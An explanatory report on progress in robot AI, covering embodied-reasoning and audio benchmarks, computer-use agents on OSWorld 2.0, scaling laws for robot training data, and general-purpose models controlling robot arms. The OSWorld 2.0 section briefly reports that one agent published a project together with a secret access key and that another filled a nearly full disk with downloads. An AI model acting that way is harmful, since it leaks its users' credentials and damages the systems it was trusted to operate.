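ERQA also seems to have understated the progress made in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on ERQA and 22 points higher on ERQA+. Small models do far better on ERQA than on ERQA+. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 36.8% on ERQA and 13.6% on ERQA+, so some of ERQA's questions probably require little spatial understanding or can be guessed. On ERQA+, Gemini 3 Pro was best at predicting what would happen next (74.0%) and worst at planning (49.0%).

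### Judging progress from video

Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM for planning and supervising robot tasks, to work from continuous video. A single photograph rarely shows whether a light bulb is tight or a trash bag is tied. The model's predecessors looked for failures in separate snapshots, while ER 2 uses the raw video, which can show a spill or a slipping grip as it happens. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how the model breaks a request into steps, passes each step to a VLA or another control program and decides when to move on.

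One of Google's tests measures how well a model can judge how much of a task is complete. The model assigns each video frame to one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right level 57.4% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. That was the best result among the models compared, including competing frontier models, so leading models still do badly on this test. Some errors matter little, since a robot can usually cope with mistaking 35% for 45%, but mistaking a half-tied bag for a finished one is worse.

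ER 2 was much better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That is precise enough for deciding when to start the next chore but marginal for pouring, because at 30 millilitres a second, an extra 0.96 seconds adds about two tablespoons to the cup.

A correct judgment can also come too late. To measure this, the Gemini Robotics team replayed recordings of robots at five frames a second and simulated the time each model took to answer. Each answer counted for every frame until the next one arrived. If a plate slips and the model needs two seconds to respond, the next ten frames count as wrong. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that many models were too slow for this kind of use. Extra reasoning improved ER 1.5's scores, particularly on questions about images and video, but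 a robot doesn't always have time for it.

*MotorMind* (2026) tested general-purpose VLMs on the decisions they would face while controlling a robot arm. Its 240 questions cover what kind of movement should come next, whether the robot is making progress and whether it has completed the current step. The models judged progress and completion so unreliably that the researchers combined these judgments with measurements from the robot itself. For example, if the fingers have closed completely, the gripper is probably empty, even if it seems to be holding something in the image.

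### How a model hears

A microphone recording speech commonly measures air pressure 16,000 times a second. Software usually cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and calculates how strong each frequency is in each piece. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running upwards. An encoder then turns the spectrogram into vectors that join the sequence, as with an image. At Google's rate of 32 tokens a second, one token covers about 31 milliseconds, or 500 measurements.

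Older voice assistants ran three programs in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. The transcript left out the speaker's tone and background sounds, such as a plate breaking. A model that processes the audio directly can use both.

Most voice systems also waited for silence before replying, so they could respond too late to someone shouting "stop". In *Moshi* (2024), Défossez and colleagues at the French laboratory Kyutai described a model that listens while it speaks. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in tokens for the user's voice and produces tokens for its own, which may be silence. The user can therefore interrupt it, and both can speak at once, as people do. Its delay was about 200 milliseconds, roughly the gap between speakers in ordinary conversation. However, Moshi has only 7 billion parameters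 and answers without reasoning first.

Product demonstrations now include voice control of larger systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed a seated person directing a computer by speech. Fortune (2026) called the interaction seamless but staged. ER 2 also accepts streamed audio and can talk with people while a robot works. Hansen and Xu give scores for ER 2's vision and its direction of robots, but not for its hearing.

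One test of general listening is *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), which has questions about speech, music and environmental sounds. The best model at its release answered about 53% of them correctly. That result is two years and several generations of models old, so it is a weak guide to what late-2026 models can do.

In a home, unlike in a clean recording, voices, a television and the robot's own motors reach the microphone as one combined signal. Two microphones help to separate these sounds. If the microphones are 20 centimetres apart, a sound from one side reaches the nearer one up to 0.6 milliseconds earlier, which indicates its direction. A model that receives a single mixed track lacks that information and may be unable to tell whether an instruction came from the robot's owner or from the television.

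### Robots that use sound

A robot can use sound to detect things that a camera can't, such as how full an opaque cup is. As water fills a cup, the column of air above it gets shorter and its pitch rises. The main frequency is roughly the speed of sound divided by four times the length of the column, so it rises from about 700 hertz with 12 centimetres of air left to about 2,900 hertz with 3 centimetres left.

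In *Making Sense of Audio Vibration for Liquid Height Estimation in Robotic Pouring* (2019), Liang and colleagues trained a network to estimate a liquid's height from the sound of pouring. They used more than 3,000 recordings of people pouring, then tested the network on a robot. The network also worked with different containers and liquids. In *See, Hear, and Feel* (2022), Li and colleagues gave a robot a camera, a touch sensor and a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations through solid material. On two tasks, pouring and packing objects tightly, the robot did best with all three, because sound revealed events that the camera could not capture. *ManiWAV* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2024) put a contact microphone in the gripper for tasks such as flipping a bagel and wiping a whiteboard, where the noise indicates whether the tool is touching the surface.

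These experiments show that sound helps with particular tasks. They provide little evidence about general-purpose models, because each team trained its own network on recordings made for its experiment. The standard VLA has no input for sound. Human video could supply training examples because it usually includes sound, but a microphone across the room picks up much less of the sound of a contact than one in the gripper.

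### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent operates software through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. The model receives a request and a screenshot, and outputs an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left and 380 from the top. A program carries out the click, waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot. This repeats until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

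The best-known test of using a computer is OSWorld, whose revised version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. The original tasks take a person about two minutes each. People complete 72.4% of the tasks in the revised version, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2% as of August 2026.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced these with 108 jobs that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a guide, match receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. The evaluators check an average of 27 results per job and report both partial credit and the share of jobs completed in full. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, had collected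 these scores by late November 2026:

| Model | Partial credit | Completed in full | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June version, run by the test's developers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August version, run by Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Offline jobs only, best of three runs, run by Google |
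| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline jobs only, run by OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified jobs and grading, run by Anthropic |

Differences in test conditions make the exact ranking unreliable, but progress since June is clear. Where full-completion rates were reported, models still left most jobs unfinished. The table omits the newest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam than GPT-6 Astra (59.3%), at less than a third of the cost. That test covers professional work more broadly, and only 34% of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

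Locating items on the screen is no longer the main obstacle for models that use computers. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and its predecessor 76.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the original OSWorld 2.0 runs, agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The best agents completed 20–24% of jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of the jobs that take more than 163 minutes.

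Qin and colleagues listed almost the same needs for long robot tasks. A planner that drops an instruction while filing an expense claim may also fail to track which vase a robot should leave on the table. Better results on long computer tasks are therefore encouraging for robot planning, especially for the requirement to work for hours without intervention.

### Why screens are easier than rooms

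Software usually waits for the next action, but a robot trying to catch a falling plate has no time to pause. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, the system paused for three seconds after every action. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps per job when it performed one action at a time, so the pauses alone took more than nine minutes, during which little usually happened. GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for a job in OpenAI's simulations, while a typical job takes a person 1.6 hours. But a job finished quickly can still include long delays before individual actions.

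This advantage disappears in a few of the jobs. Six of the 108 have screens that keep changing between the screenshot and the click, such as a booking page with a moving pop-up window. In ten others, new information arrives while the agent is working. These jobs are more like acting in a physical room than the rest are, and XLANG Lab and its collaborators count changing conditions among the agents' main weaknesses.

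Many mistakes on a computer can also be undone. An agent can restore a deleted paragraph or reload a form, but a robot that breaks a glass can't reverse the damage. Some computer actions, such as sending emails and making payments, are also hard to take back. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, one agent published a project together with a secret access key. Another found that the disk had only 398 megabytes free, then filled it by downloading 372 megabytes of audio.

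Practice is also easier to arrange for computer use than for robots. Developers can copy a virtual computer, run many copies at once and reset each one to the same starting state. A failed attempt damages nothing, and nobody has to tidy up by hand before the next one. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes how the company is turning real contract work into training tasks of this kind. DreamZero's developers, by contrast, needed hundreds of hours of teleoperation. Practice on long computer jobs still costs money, because the model is expensive to run. Each OSWorld 2.0 attempt cost about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $25 with GPT-5.5.

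A click also has the same effect every time if it lands on the right button, whereas the result of a grasp depends on friction, weight and the exact position of each finger, most of which a screenshot doesn't show. Computer-use scores therefore give evidence about planning and persistence, but almost none about handling objects.

### What perception scores predict about control

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs that answer questions about images better also control robots better, which would let developers choose a robot's backbone by its test scores. The researchers added the same small output network to each of nine open VLMs, trained them all in the same way on robot data and compared them in three simulated environments. In Calvin, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row in an unfamiliar scene, VLMs with higher question-answering scores also controlled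 the robot better. The researchers found no such relation in SimplerEnv or Libero.

KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine models with 1.7 billion parameters, illustrates the mismatch. It came last in Calvin, completing an average of 3.1 tasks out of five, but first in SimplerEnv, with 60.4%. The largest model, with about 31 billion parameters, came last in SimplerEnv, with 44.8%.

Chance may explain part of this. Each SimplerEnv score is based on 96 attempts, so its standard error is about 5 points, which is too large to reliably separate most of the models. In Libero, seven of the nine models scored between 43.0% and 46.8%, leaving little difference for any test score to predict. The study also covered only models with up to about 31 billion parameters, all in simulation. It does not rule out a stronger relation among much larger models.

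In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used VLMs that had received extra training on questions about robots and space as backbones. The training improved one model by about 20% at pointing to the right place in an image, and another by 60% on questions about robot recordings. But none of the retrained models controlled the simulated robot in Calvin better than the original VLM, and most did slightly worse.

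The main problem was in the vision encoder. When the researchers froze it during robot training, success in SimplerEnv fell by about half for two of the models and by three quarters for a third. They then trained another VLM to predict robot movements from real photographs, and used it as a backbone with its encoder frozen. Success stayed at 28% when this extra training changed only the language part, but rose to 45.7% when it changed the encoder too. A likely reason is that captions rarely mention the exact positions a grasp depends on.

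General pretraining still matters a great deal, and performance in both Calvin and SimplerEnv collapsed without it. A backbone needs broad visual knowledge, but beyond a certain level, higher question-answering scores do not reliably make it better at controlling a robot. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) looks for a better predictor of control performance by comparing the model's internal features with recorded robot movements. For ordinary VLMs, developers could calculate this measure before any robot training.

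Perception scores are more informative about planners. The Gemini Robotics team tested the same VLA with two planners on eight long tasks, such as sorting trash and packing a suitcase. The planners were Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which scores higher on embodied-reasoning tests. Failures fell from 44.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 22% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Most of the improvement came from fewer planning errors, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. Errors in judging when a step was complete fell from 6% to 4%. The comparison involves only two planners from one company, but it used physical robots and changed only the planner.

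Hansen and Xu went further in separating planning from movement. They tested ER 2 with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation and with a person who carried out its instructions by teleoperation. When a person controls the robot, a failure is unlikely to come from clumsy movement. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three tests. But even a perfect planner would not prevent the VLA's own failures. With ER 1.5 as the planner, these accounted for 9 of the remaining 22 percentage points, and planning errors accounted for another 9.

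## Experiments on more data and larger models

Language models improved so regularly with more text, parameters and computation that developers learned to estimate a large model's error from experiments with small ones. If robot models behave the same way, forecasters can use the results of 2026 to estimate those of 2029. So far the pattern is clearest in how closely a model predicts recorded movements, which is only one of the factors that determine how often a robot finishes a task.

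### How a power law works

The usual formula for such improvement is a power law. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the company relates a model's error to the amount of data it was trained on:

L(D) = (K / D)ᵅ

In the formula L = KD^(−α), L is the error in predicting the next movements, D is the amount of data, and K and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. If α is 0.1, doubling the data lowers the error by about 7%, ten times as much data lowers it by 21%, and halving the error takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much data. If α is 0.3, halving the error takes only about ten times as much. A small difference in α can therefore determine whether collecting enough data to reach a goal is practical.

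On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend beyond the data. But the formula above sets no lower limit on the prediction error, so it must fail at some point, because people reach for the same cup along different paths and no amount of data lets a model predict exactly which path the next person will take.

### Xiaomi's experiments with up to 20,000 hours

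*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made by handling objects with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, factories and offices. For its experiments on scale, Xiaomi trained a model with 5 billion parameters on much less data: about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours.

More data lowered the error on recordings that the team had kept out of training. With the two smaller amounts of data, this error fell at first and then rose as training continued, a sign that the model was memorizing its examples. The team then trained the models on the same robot data and tested them on four household jobs, such as storing shoes and packing a bag. The robot data included these jobs, but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

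| Hours of gripper recordings | Success on physical robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The failure rates in the last three rows are 47%, 31% and 25%. They fit a power law with α of about 0.3, in which each doubling of the data removes roughly 19% of the remaining failures. Three points are too few to establish a power law, but if this one held, the failure rate would be about 15% at 100,000 hours, and reaching 1% would take some 900 million hours. Developers who need high reliability on one job collect data on that job instead, which is far cheaper.

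The success rate also rose with model size, from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Model size affected the error in predicting movements less than the amount of data did, so Xiaomi's researchers consider data the main bottleneck for now.

The company did not repeat the comparison at 100,000 hours, but it tested the full model on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The model succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at single-skill tasks, 57.1% at longer tasks that were in the training data and 32.1% at new combinations of skills, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier model on the new combinations. This is real progress on the requirement to recombine skills, although the model still failed in about two-thirds of its attempts at new combinations.

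### Generalist AI's larger collections

Generalist AI trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings. It pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of data, trained them further on 16 sets of tasks and found that the final error followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data. The tasks included sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve with more data.

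More pretraining also raised success on physical robots when the team had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks. But the highest rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings. Generalist's later model GEN-1, released in April 2026, needed much less task data. According to company figures cited by The Robot Report, it averaged 99% success with about one hour of robot data per task, while earlier models reached 64% on the same tasks.

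Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports that GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining. The team tested the model on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. With a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input, it succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small updates to its parameters, based on five minutes of recordings per task, raised this to 83%. The developers had not trained the model specifically to learn from demonstrations in its input.

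If this holds for harder tasks, a robot's owner could teach it a new chore in minutes. It is less certain how well the robot would then cope with new surroundings or objects. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI (2026), an online publication, that changes of background were basically "solved", at least for his company. He said a different backpack was harder. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may not know what to do with buckles.

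Generalist's experiments also show that hours of recording are a crude measure of training data. A model trained on two datasets from one supplier predicted movements about 3% less accurately than models trained on either dataset alone, although a second measure of fit improved. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews earlier work on robot scaling, reports that new objects and surroundings often help more than further recordings of the same situation. It also mentions an analysis of many robot-learning studies that found approximate power laws for data, model size and computation.

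### From prediction error to finished tasks

A computer can calculate prediction error from recordings in minutes, without a robot. In several studies, the error also changes in a regular way with more data or training. *EgoScale* (2026), an NVIDIA project, trained a VLA on up to 20,000 hours of egocentric video with labelled hand movements. Each time the data grew by a given factor, the error fell by nearly the same amount (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit). Robots that started from models with lower errors also completed more of their tasks. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports a formula that closely predicted a robot model's error as the model trained repeatedly on a limited dataset. In the same study, however, models trained without artificially varied images did poorly when real conditions changed.

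A model's average accuracy over all movements can hide errors in the few that decide the outcome. When a robot plugs in a charger, an error of a few millimetres matters at the socket but not during the reaching, lifting and carrying that take up most of the task. Yu and colleagues compared two robot models that predicted recorded charger movements about equally well. On a physical robot, one plugged in the charger in nine of ten attempts and the other in four of ten.

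The tolerance of a task strongly affects how much data it needs. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested this on inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, using demonstrations from scripts or trained controllers. On all three tasks the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations. A second formula describes what happens as the required precision increases:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

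N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the tolerance, or permitted error, and a, b and c are constants. If c is zero and a robot needs 100 demonstrations for a tolerance of 2 millimetres and 1,000 for 1 millimetre, it would need 100,000 for half a millimetre. The first halving of the tolerance multiplies the data needed by 10, and the second multiplies it by 100. A general controller could therefore clear tables reliably long before it could assemble electronics, even if both abilities improve with data.

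### Following human movements with a whole body

Results are more favourable for the lowest layer of control, which keeps a humanoid upright. Developers often train it by motion tracking, in which the controller receives a sequence of poses from a recording of a person and has to move the robot's joints to match them without falling. For *Humanoid-GPT*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 2 billion frames of such motion, about 200 times as many as most earlier trackers used. Their largest controller followed 92.58% of unfamiliar motions in simulation without falling.

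The researchers first sorted the recordings into a few hundred groups of similar motions and trained a separate controller on each by trial and error in simulation. They then trained a single transformer to imitate all these controllers. The final network has up to 80 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models, and a version running on a gaming graphics card computes a command in under 1.5 milliseconds.

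Qi and colleagues also trained an older type of network, a temporal convolutional network, which makes it possible to separate the effect of more data from that of the new architecture. The large version of this network followed 79.85% of the motions after training on 2 million frames and 89.05% after training on 2 billion, a gain of 9.2 points. On the same 2 billion frames, the largest transformer scored 3.5 points higher. That difference partly reflects the transformer's size, because a transformer with 22 million parameters scored only 1.4 points higher than the older network. Architecture had a clearer effect on accuracy. Body parts were on average 56 millimetres from their targets with the older network and 43 millimetres with the smallest transformer.

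With the size of the transformer fixed, gains from more data were already shrinking. Going from 2 million to 20 million frames added 2.8 points, while going from 200 million to 2 billion added 2.2. The 2 billion frames also overstate the variety of the data, because Qi and colleagues made the collection about five times larger by adding sped-up and slowed-down copies. *SONIC* (2025) reports a similar trend in a separate system from NVIDIA, which improved steadily as the company enlarged its controller from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters and trained it on more than 100 million frames from 700 hours of motion capture.

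On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, Qi and colleagues' controller reproduced four dances that were absent from its training data. Dancing is a demanding test of balance, but the floor doesn't move. The team removed recordings that involved objects, such as sitting on a chair, and motions such as climbing stairs. The controller is also a tracker, so it needs to be given a motion to follow. A tracker can carry out movements reliably for a general controller, but the layers above it still have to choose the movements and handle the plates.

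### Backbones from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters

Yu and colleagues tested whether a larger VLM makes a better backbone. They froze six VLMs of different sizes and trained the same kind of action expert for each, with the same demonstrations and amount of training. The table shows the results on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects and surroundings of the LIBERO tasks. Of the simulated benchmarks, this is the one where the largest backbone brought the biggest gain in average success.

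| Backbone | Parameters | Success on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 29.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 23.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 22.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 45.1% |

The largest backbone performed much better than the others, but the results do not fit a smooth relationship between size and performance. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and Cosmos-Reason2 did no better with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

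Besides being larger than the others, the DeepSeek model comes from another developer and has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. This is why it takes a median of 216 milliseconds per action chunk in simulation, less than twice as long as a backbone with 2 billion parameters. It also received 568 input tokens per observation, while the others received 212. Any of these differences, or the data DeepSeek used for pretraining, could explain part of the gain. A cleaner experiment would use the same inputs to compare models from one family at several sizes, up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

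Success was more closely related to model size when demonstrations were scarce. With five demonstrations per task on LIBERO's Goal tasks, the Cosmos models succeeded 39.4% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 60.6% with 8 billion and 61.2% with 32 billion, while the DeepSeek-based model succeeded 77.4% of the time. With 50 demonstrations, the two largest models both succeeded about 95% of the time. The DeepSeek-based model with ten demonstrations matched the smallest model with 50. A large backbone can apparently replace some robot data, at least on simulated tabletop tasks.

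The physical test was the charger task, in which a robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and insert it into a power strip. From familiar positions, the model with the DeepSeek backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the one with 2 billion parameters in 4 of 10. All of these failures occurred during insertion. From new positions, the models succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and 5 of 15, respectively. The larger model's successful attempts were also faster, with a median of 114 seconds compared with 147. It took longer to compute each chunk but finished sooner because it needed less time to align the plug.

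Yu and colleagues also tested a third backbone, taken from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts from familiar positions and 7 of 15 from new ones. With so few attempts, it is hard to tell whether it performs better or worse than the DeepSeek model. A much smaller backbone with extensive robot training may therefore do about as well as a very large one without that training, and the smaller one can run on far less hardware.

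### Four ways to collect movement data

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data because it records the commands sent to the actual robot. It is also the slowest method, since every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first foundation model.

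With hand-held grippers, people can collect training data without a robot. A person carries a pair of grippers like the robot's own, while sensors and cameras record where the grippers go and what they touch. By November 2025, Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours of data a week with its devices and robots, about 50 times Physical Intelligence's earlier rate. But a person's arm can reach around corners where a robot's cannot, and the recordings contain no commands for the robot's joints or wheels. Xiaomi therefore followed its 100,000 hours of gripper recordings with another 10,000 hours of training data, mostly from its own robots.

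Training in simulation is easy to repeat, and the results transfer well to physical robots where contact is simple. Qi and colleagues trained their dancing humanoid entirely in simulation. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, then ran it on physical robots without further training. This is some of the best evidence for transfer between bodies, although it concerns legs, not hands. Hands depend on friction and small deformations, which simulators reproduce poorly. Understanding AI describes a simulated robot that learned to hold a hammer with an awkward grip that would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulated friction was inaccurate.

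Egocentric video needs only a person and a camera, so it is the easiest data to collect in large amounts. However, software has to estimate the hand's position from the image, and the video doesn't record grip force. Whether such video helps also depends on the robot model's earlier training. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), working with Physical Intelligence, tested this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They pretrained VLAs on increasingly varied robot data, then trained each one on a set of tasks, with and without recordings of people. The test included situations that appeared only in the human recordings.

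The human recordings nearly doubled performance in the situations that only people had demonstrated, provided the robot data covered enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. When the robot data had little variety, the recordings made no useful difference. Kareer and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal features. A network trained on one robot may represent a gripper near a cup and a hand near a cup in unrelated ways. After training on many bodies, it represents the two similarly, so what it learns about one applies to the other.

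Training can start with human video instead of robot data, as it did in *EgoScale* and the experiments of Ma and colleagues, which both still found gains after robot training. Those studies used tens of thousands of hours of video with labelled hand movements, while Kareer and colleagues added human recordings to a model that already controlled robots. The models in all three studies also needed some robot data.

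### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that collecting data this way will take far too long. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large VLM. Text alone gives a similar figure, since 15 trillion tokens are about 10.5 trillion words, which would take about 100,000 years to read at 200 words a minute without a break. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the VLM's would take about 100,000 years.

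Simulation and online video could both supply more training data for robots, but each has limitations. An error of less than a millimetre in a simulation can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from two-dimensional images is an unsolved problem.

The rate of data collection has changed a great deal since Goldberg published the argument in August 2025. By April 2026, Generalist had more than half a million hours (57 years) of data, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. At 10,000 hours a week, it adds 59 years of data per calendar year. Most of this data comes from people with wearable grippers, so it is not robot data in Goldberg's strict sense, but it trains robots successfully.

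Even so, collecting 100,000 years of data at that rate would take about 1,700 years. If the company doubled its rate every year from 2027, it would have about 500 years of data by the end of 2029, or half a percent of Goldberg's figure. Other companies are collecting data too, and *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* argues that larger robot fleets, simulation and human video could together provide enough. But recorded movements are unlikely to match the volume of language data within three years.

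A robot may not need that much data. Goldberg's comparison treats an hour of reading and an hour of movement as equivalent, but a robot model's backbone already contains what the VLM or video generator learned from the web, so the model has a narrower subject to learn from movement data. GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from minutes of examples after pretraining on data that amounted to a tiny fraction of 100,000 years. But Xiaomi's figures suggest that broad data alone reduces failures slowly. If their trend continued, 99% success in new rooms would take 900 million hours of data, or about 100,000 years. The match with Goldberg's number is a coincidence, but his concern would still apply to a robot that has to be reliable everywhere without being taught each job.

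Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he proposes a faster way to get there. He wants engineers to combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data as they do it. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the package sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. The weakness of this plan is that the data would lack variety. A robot learns little about opening a dishwasher from sorting another million packages, so companies would have to move from each job to a similar one, and the range of skills would grow slowly.

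### Getting more from the same data

Better training can make up for some missing data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents VLAct, a backbone that its developers trained on open robot datasets with only 16 graphics processors. They had noticed that a backbone trained with a single action expert may work well only with that expert. When they attached a different one, performance dropped sharply.

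VLAct therefore trains with three kinds of action expert at once, so the backbone has to represent movements in a form that all three can use. It also freezes the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers, and mixes image captions into the training data, to protect what the VLM learned from the web. Robots share output numbers for corresponding movements, such as opening a gripper, and have separate ones for the rest.

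In comparisons that changed only the backbone, VLAct raised success by 7.6 to 21.4 points. On a simulated humanoid missing from its pretraining data, it succeeded in 49.5% of attempts with a fifth of the available demonstrations, while NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 47.6% with all of them. This second comparison is between complete models with different training histories, so VLAct's recipe may not be the only reason it needed fewer demonstrations. But the result is relevant to the requirement to transfer to new bodies, where the key measure is how much new robot data a model needs.

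On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks that test precision, memory and the ability to complete long jobs and follow open-ended instructions, the recipe did not make up for a lack of broad data. VLAct scored 10.66 points out of 100 and completed 7.6% of attempts. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, with its 100,000 hours of recordings, scored 20.07 but still completed only 13.9%.

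## General-purpose models controlling robots without robot training

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has matched the RoboDojo result of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* without any further training on robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had completed 13.9% of its attempts after training on 100,000 hours of recorded movements. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and promoted its skill at using computers and building 3D designs. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture.

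The change from earlier models was large. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which examines what new models can do, had found that models issuing low-level commands to a robot arm completed at most 5.5% of their tasks. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 early attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

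In direct control, a general-purpose model issues the movement commands, without a robot-trained model to carry them out. Ordinary software still calculates the joint angles that put the hand in the requested position (inverse kinematics). In hybrid control, the general-purpose model supervises or corrects a model or controller trained for robots.

### One turn of the control loop

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) connected Astra to robots through a small program called GPT-GEAR and ran more than 2,000 trials. Each turn, Astra receives the current camera images and the arm's position, and replies with a shift in metres, a rotation, a gripper opening between 0 and 1 and a maximum number of control steps. The program allows shifts of up to 20 centimetres per command and 1 centimetre per step, and normally stops after ten steps. It rejects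 positions that the joints cannot reach but does not check for collisions. It then returns new images and the remaining distance to the target.

Suppose a mug appears to be 14 centimetres in front of the gripper and 3 centimetres to the left. Astra requests the whole movement, about 14.3 centimetres, but the step limit stops the gripper after 10. The new image shows that the mug is a centimetre further left than it seemed, so the next command is about 4 centimetres forward and 2 to the left. Astra then closes the gripper, lifts it and checks in the next image whether the mug has come up too. On selected difficult tabletop tasks, an attempt took 20 to 35 commands on average.

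Zhou and colleagues varied the information that Astra received to see what helped. With plain images, it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts at four tasks. Adding the cameras' positions and lens data raised this to 60.0%, and a map of the true distance to every visible surface raised it to 67.5%. Each figure comes from only 40 attempts, so the differences are weak evidence at best. In three examples, Astra's own distance estimates were off by an average of 2 to 4 centimetres, an error small enough for approaching a mug but far too large for inserting a plug.

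Touch data made a clearer difference. On five tasks such as inserting an HDMI plug, with 100 attempts per setting, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when the program gave it the measured forces as numbers instead of images. A rising number is easier to interpret as a blocked plug than a sensor image, which looks nothing like a photograph. Astra responded to rising numbers by backing off and correcting the angle.

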